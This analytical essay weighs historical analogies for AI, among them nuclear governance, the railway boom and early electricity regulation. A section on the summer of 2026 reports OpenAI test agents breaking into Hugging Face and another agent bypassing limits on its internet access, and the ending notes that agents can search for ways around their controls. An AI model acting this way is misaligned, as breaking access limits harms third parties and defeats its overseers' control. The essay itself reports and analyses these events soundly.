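In this invented example, research has grown by about a quarter after one year and sevenfold after two. The example shows why a long period of modest effects would not rule out a sudden acceleration.

The weak point is the assumption that a unit of AI work can replace a unit of human work. Suppose AI could do 90 percent of the work on a project instantly. People would still do the remaining tenth at the old speed, so the project could go at most

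1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 times as fast.

That is only just enough for a century of progress in a decade. If AI could do half the work, progress could at most double in speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that slow experiments will hold back fields such as drug development more than mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor think that much of the most valuable knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, and that societies will not let anyone speed those experiments up much.

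MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start preparing now, whereas Hanson advises waiting. Their proposals include spreading data centres across democratic countries, removing rules that would stop officials from using advanced AI, and starting to design laws for digital beings and for property in space. They think some agreements, such as a promise to share power, are possible only before the acceleration begins. This seems right, because a country that already has a decisive lead has little reason to make such a promise. But it seems too early to write detailed property law for space, just as nobody could have written the factory rules in 1750.

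The R Street Institute is more pessimistic about very fast change, comparing planning for a singularity to revising the tax code during a zombie apocalypse. But people can prepare to decide quickly even when they don't know what they will have to decide. Messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so the two governments set up a direct line the following year.

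### AI as the atomic bomb

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. The usual reason for choosing this precedent is the scale of the possible harm. Nuclear technology also has peaceful uses, and rival countries competed to develop it.

Some of these works draw on the 1940s, when governments briefly considered radical measures. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have given an international body control of the raw materials for nuclear weapons and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve the American lead and rejected it. One work in the review concludes that no rival will accept an AI agreement that locks in another country's advantage. Governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after the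 superpowers could destroy each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project despite its wartime security. He therefore rejects plans to leave most AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, because rivals would be close behind and there would be little time to do it. The argument is fairly strong, since an AI company is unlikely to keep secrets better than Los Alamos did.

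Many proposals call for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Hatz finds that most analyses of this idea also stress its limits. Software is harder to inspect than uranium, private companies develop most AI, and no event like Hiroshima has made governments agree about the danger. Several authors propose tracking the advanced chips that AI needs, because these are physical objects that come from a few suppliers. But chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and anyone who gets hold of a trained model can copy it.

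Hatz argues that critics who list such differences overlook what the analogy is for. It gives people concepts such as deterrence, helps them spot policies that will fail, and makes it respectable to discuss radical proposals. None of these uses requires AI to be much like a bomb. She is right about the concepts, but the case for the other two uses is weaker. People know from experience with software that it is difficult to inspect, so at most they thought to consider the problem because of nuclear history. And statesmen once discussed an international monopoly but never set one up, so their discussions are hardly evidence that one would work.

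A single precedent can also keep people from considering others, as it did for the students who read about the general and the fortress. RAND's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* compares AI with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering as well as nuclear technology. Encryption is probably the best match for a trained model, because both are information that people can copy. The American government treated strong encryption as a munition for much of the 1990s and restricted its export. But programmers abroad could write their own, and the government dropped most of the controls in 2000. Someone who thought first of encryption would expect people to get around limits on copying AI models, while someone who thought first of uranium might expect those limits to hold for decades.

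### Has technology always made life better?

Schlott's *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (November 2026), a commentary published by the libertarian Cato Institute, concludes that technology makes lives better. Several others reach the same conclusion by listing old fears. The investment firm a16z, which invests in AI, claims that every technology that mattered set off a moral panic. Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* lists nine such panics, from Socrates' worries about writing to the "bicycle face" that supposedly threatened cyclists in the 1890s. Townhall's *Free AI* (2026) adds that predictions of mass unemployment have repeatedly failed.

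The law professor Matthew Tokson has argued that technological history supports neither easy optimism nor the view that little will change, and this seems a better reading than either. The optimists are right about the average over two centuries, since most people now live longer and own far more than their ancestors did. But the hand-loom weavers of Manchester did not live to see most of these gains. Farming took even longer to improve some people's lives. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them.

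The list of panics is also selected by outcome. It includes the bicycle and the Kodak camera, where the worriers now look silly, but not asbestos or leaded petrol, where they were right. Sometimes things turned out well because people worried. Dossier points out that the sewing machine created more jobs for seamstresses than it destroyed. But many of those jobs were in dangerous workshops, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite fire safety in the American garment industry as a case where competition lowered standards until regulation raised them.

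Dossier's other example is the cash machine. The number of American bank tellers rose for decades after banks introduced the machines, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. But the number has fallen steeply since about 2010 as customers have moved to banking on their phones, so data ending in 2007 would have been misleading about how technology affects teller jobs in the long run.

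Horses had a similar history. Railways increased the demand for them, and by about 1915 American farms and cities had some 26 million horses and mules. By 1960 about 3 million were left. In a paper presented at the Hoover Institution, Matthew Lowenstein uses the horse to predict how people would fare in a world with superintelligent AI. He argues that trade would probably not protect people. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that someone who is worse at everything can still gain by trading, but the theory does not guarantee that person a living. Horses could still pull carts in 1930, but for many owners the work was no longer worth the cost of feed.

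The comparison with horses is far from exact, because people own AI, vote and write laws. It is still a reply to the argument that technology has always created new work, since technology created new work for horses too, but only for about a century.

Other writers think the fight over who benefits matters more than the technology. Bateman and Merchant (2026), in a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, discuss the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Merchant thinks employers are using AI to weaken skilled workers, as earlier employers did with the new textile machines. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* argues from earlier resistance to printing and industry that opponents of AI will lose. But opposition has sometimes succeeded, and these cases are easy to forget because the machines were never built. Opposition helped to end the American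 supersonic airliner and to stop most new nuclear power stations in the United States for decades.

### How fast is AI spreading?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if AI improves quickly, and the evidence from 2026 mostly fits. The research group METR measures AI systems by the length of task they can complete with a 50 percent success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above sixteen hours. Several estimates from 2026, including those of the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, put the doubling time of such measures at about four months. At that rate, task length roughly quadrupled between November 2025 and July 2026. Over the same period, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18 percent to about 22 percent in the US Census Bureau's business survey.

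American firms are adopting AI more slowly than it is improving, but faster than factories adopted electric motors. If the share of firms using AI keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach half by early 2031, a little over eight years after ChatGPT appeared. Electric motors took nearly forty years from Edison's first power stations to supply half of factory power. The comparison is rough because a firm counts as a user even if it only drafts a few emails with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly prefer to measure hours of use. In 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

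Present uses of AI may also be a poor guide to later ones. In Microsoft's *We are an information revolution species*, the historian Ada Palmer notes that printing produced bulky Bibles in 1450, pocket books forty years later, and networks of pamphleteers twenty years after that. A survey of Bible buyers in 1455 would have revealed little about the readers Luther later reached.

The figures for all firms do not test MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument very well either, because the acceleration they describe could begin in a few AI laboratories while most dentists and builders had changed nothing. Testing it would require measuring how much of their own research the laboratories can hand over to AI.

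### Data centres and railway shares

People often compare the AI boom to the railway boom. Wooldridge (2025), in *AI's Future May Be Written in Railroads' Past*, finds the parallels extraordinary. The investor Tunguz, in *2026 predictions*, forecast that data centre spending would reach 3.5 percent of American national income in 2026 and likened this to the expansion of the railroads.

As a share of the economy, the Railway Mania was still larger than the AI build-out. British railway spending peaked at about £44 million in 1847, or about 7 to 9 percent of national income, which is estimated at roughly £500 million to £650 million. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a total of about $725 billion in 2026. That is a little over 2 percent of an American economy of around $32 trillion, though some of the money goes abroad or to things other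 than AI, and other companies are building too. AI's share is therefore between a quarter and half of the railways' peak share.

But AI equipment has to earn its money back much sooner. Suppose that investors want 10 percent a year and that a chip lasts five years. Each dollar they spend must then bring in, after running costs,

0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) ≈ 26 cents a year.

A railway that lasts fifty years needs to earn only about 10 pence a year on each pound. Buildings and power lines last longer than chips, so a data centre needs to earn less than 26 cents a year on each dollar. Even so, Britain kept a useful railway network after investors lost their money, and a country left with old chips after a failed boom would have much less of use.

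We can't infer much about how important AI will become from whether its investors make or lose money. Railways transformed Britain, but people who bought railway shares in 1845 were still disappointed by their returns.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, after another agent bypassed limits on its internet access, the company paused further training and some other work with its most capable models. That month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, and at the White House six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

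This looks much like the pattern Loke found, in which scientists or companies restrain themselves after an event makes a danger believable. The field was small, the leading figures supported restraint, and the companies had reason to fear government action. They also reacted to less harm than usual. Nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face, whereas Parliament required good railway brakes only after about eighty people had died near Armagh.

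The response was also weaker, because no court can enforce the White House accord, whereas the brakes law applied to every railway. *AI #195*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 by 19 November. When Amodei published a second essay soon afterwards, he was still explaining what a law on AI should contain.

New models alone do not show that the pauses failed. The biologists at Asilomar also resumed work, but under new rules. OpenAI has since agreed to let in outside evaluators of some kind, which could be a similar change. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the biologists' 1974 halt, although Townhall's columnist doubts that coordinated slowdowns have ever worked. The biologists had an easier task, because a few months' delay cost them little money.

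### Lessons from early electricity regulation

By the 1880s a tangle of wires hung above New York's streets. A state law of 1884 told companies to bury them, and the companies fought it in court. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks touched a live wire and died above a crowd in the middle of the day. That winter the city cut down many of the wires, and much of New York relied on candles and gas for light at the new year.

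Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, used such deaths to demand a ban on the alternating current his rivals sold. He also argued against burying the wires, although burying them dealt with the real danger. Gas companies, which were losing customers, also encouraged the alarm.

Insurers did more lasting good. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters issued wiring rules in 1881, and owners who followed them paid less for fire insurance. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s, and in 1897 engineers and insurers agreed on a national code. In Britain, small local power stations made electricity expensive, so in 1926 Parliament set up a public board to build a national grid. Britain caught up with the best American practice in about nine years.

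People have drawn several lessons for AI from this history, and some need the analogy much more than others:

| Lesson | How far it depends on AI being like electricity |
|---|---|
| Have proposals ready for the first serious accident | Very little, since steamboats and railways give the same lesson |
| Expect companies to use accidents for their own ends | Very little, since this happens in most industries |
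| Give early experts a part in writing the rules | Somewhat, since it assumes they agree on what is safe |
| Build shared facilities with public money | Somewhat, since a grid was cheaper than many separate networks |
| Let insurers and testing laboratories set standards | Heavily |
| Meter computing power, as utilities meter current | Heavily |

Insurers could price electrical fires because they were common and mostly separate, so one year's claims helped to predict the next. A very large AI accident might have no earlier claims behind it and could hit many policyholders at once. Insurance should work better for frequent, limited harms from AI, such as bad medical advice. Testing is another difference, since an electrical switch that passes a laboratory test will behave in much the same way in a kitchen, but an AI agent may meet situations that nobody tested.

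The comparison with electricity metering has a similar weakness. A utility can limit how much electricity a household uses because the household needs a continuous supply. Training a large model also takes a lot of computing power, which a regulator could measure. But once the model is trained, others can run copies of it with far less.

Edison's behaviour is the most useful part of this history. Mowshowitz reported that in the autumn of 2026 someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It resembled a rival AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, but was weaker. A company may sincerely fear its own technology and still prefer rules that suit it, so legislators need advisers who do not work for such companies.

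Some writers draw the opposite lesson from the past. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a cycle in which people greet a new technology with wonder, then fear it, then pass brittle laws that protect established companies. One good example is the British Electric Lighting Act of 1882, which let local authorities buy out a company after 21 years on poor terms for shareholders. Investors stayed away until Parliament doubled the period in 1888. But the American electrical wiring code was not brittle, because its writers kept revising it.

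Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* advises governments to concentrate on a technology's effects. The electrical wiring code worked, but it does not fit that advice neatly, because it set rules for installing wires that applied before any particular house had caught fire.

### A machine that acts and helps to build its successor

None of these cases includes a machine that pursues a goal in ways its makers did not intend, or one that does much of the research on its own replacement. The usual reply is that every new technology has seemed unprecedented. Kitson (2026) writes in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* that newspapers in the 1940s called the electronic computer a "controlled monster" that might soon take control. Gardner, in *The History of Technology is Most Relevant*, describes the history of new technologies as one of people "blinking in amazement", and adds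 that most historians now think people lead and technology follows.

This reply works only against people whose sole argument is a feeling that AI is new. If someone makes a specific claim about AI, we can check whether earlier technologies had the same property. The warnings also come from a different source this time. As Townhall notes, Amodei and other AI executives say they want to slow AI down, whereas Gutenberg and Stephenson did not ask for restraints on printing and locomotives. Some AI makers may gain from seeming powerful, but a pause or an outside inspector would be a disadvantage to them.

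Earlier technologies also sped up their own development to some extent. Engineers used machine tools to make better machine tools, and they have designed computers on computers for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do a gradually larger share of AI research, with no sudden moment of self-improvement. It would be new for AI to improve itself with so little human work that people no longer set the pace.

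It is unclear how close that is. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, listed an essay that uses two case studies to argue that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. In November Mowshowitz thought that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year. The disagreement has narrowed, because Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that his framework holds unless something like self-improvement produces a discontinuity. He still argues that no laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work.

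AI's ability to act also has older parallels, but mostly in living things. Dangerous machines such as boilers cannot try to escape. Animals, employees and armies can all act against the wishes of those in charge of them, and people have managed them with fences, contracts and courts. The organisms that worried biologists at Asilomar could have spread by themselves, though they could not have planned to.

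Narayanan and Kapoor would control AI agents with methods from ordinary computer security, such as giving each program access only to what it needs and stopping it automatically when it crosses a limit. These methods are sensible, and the attack on Hugging Face does not show that they cannot work, since OpenAI may have applied them badly. But an AI agent can search for ways around its controls, and the people who wrote electrical wiring codes never had to plan for that.
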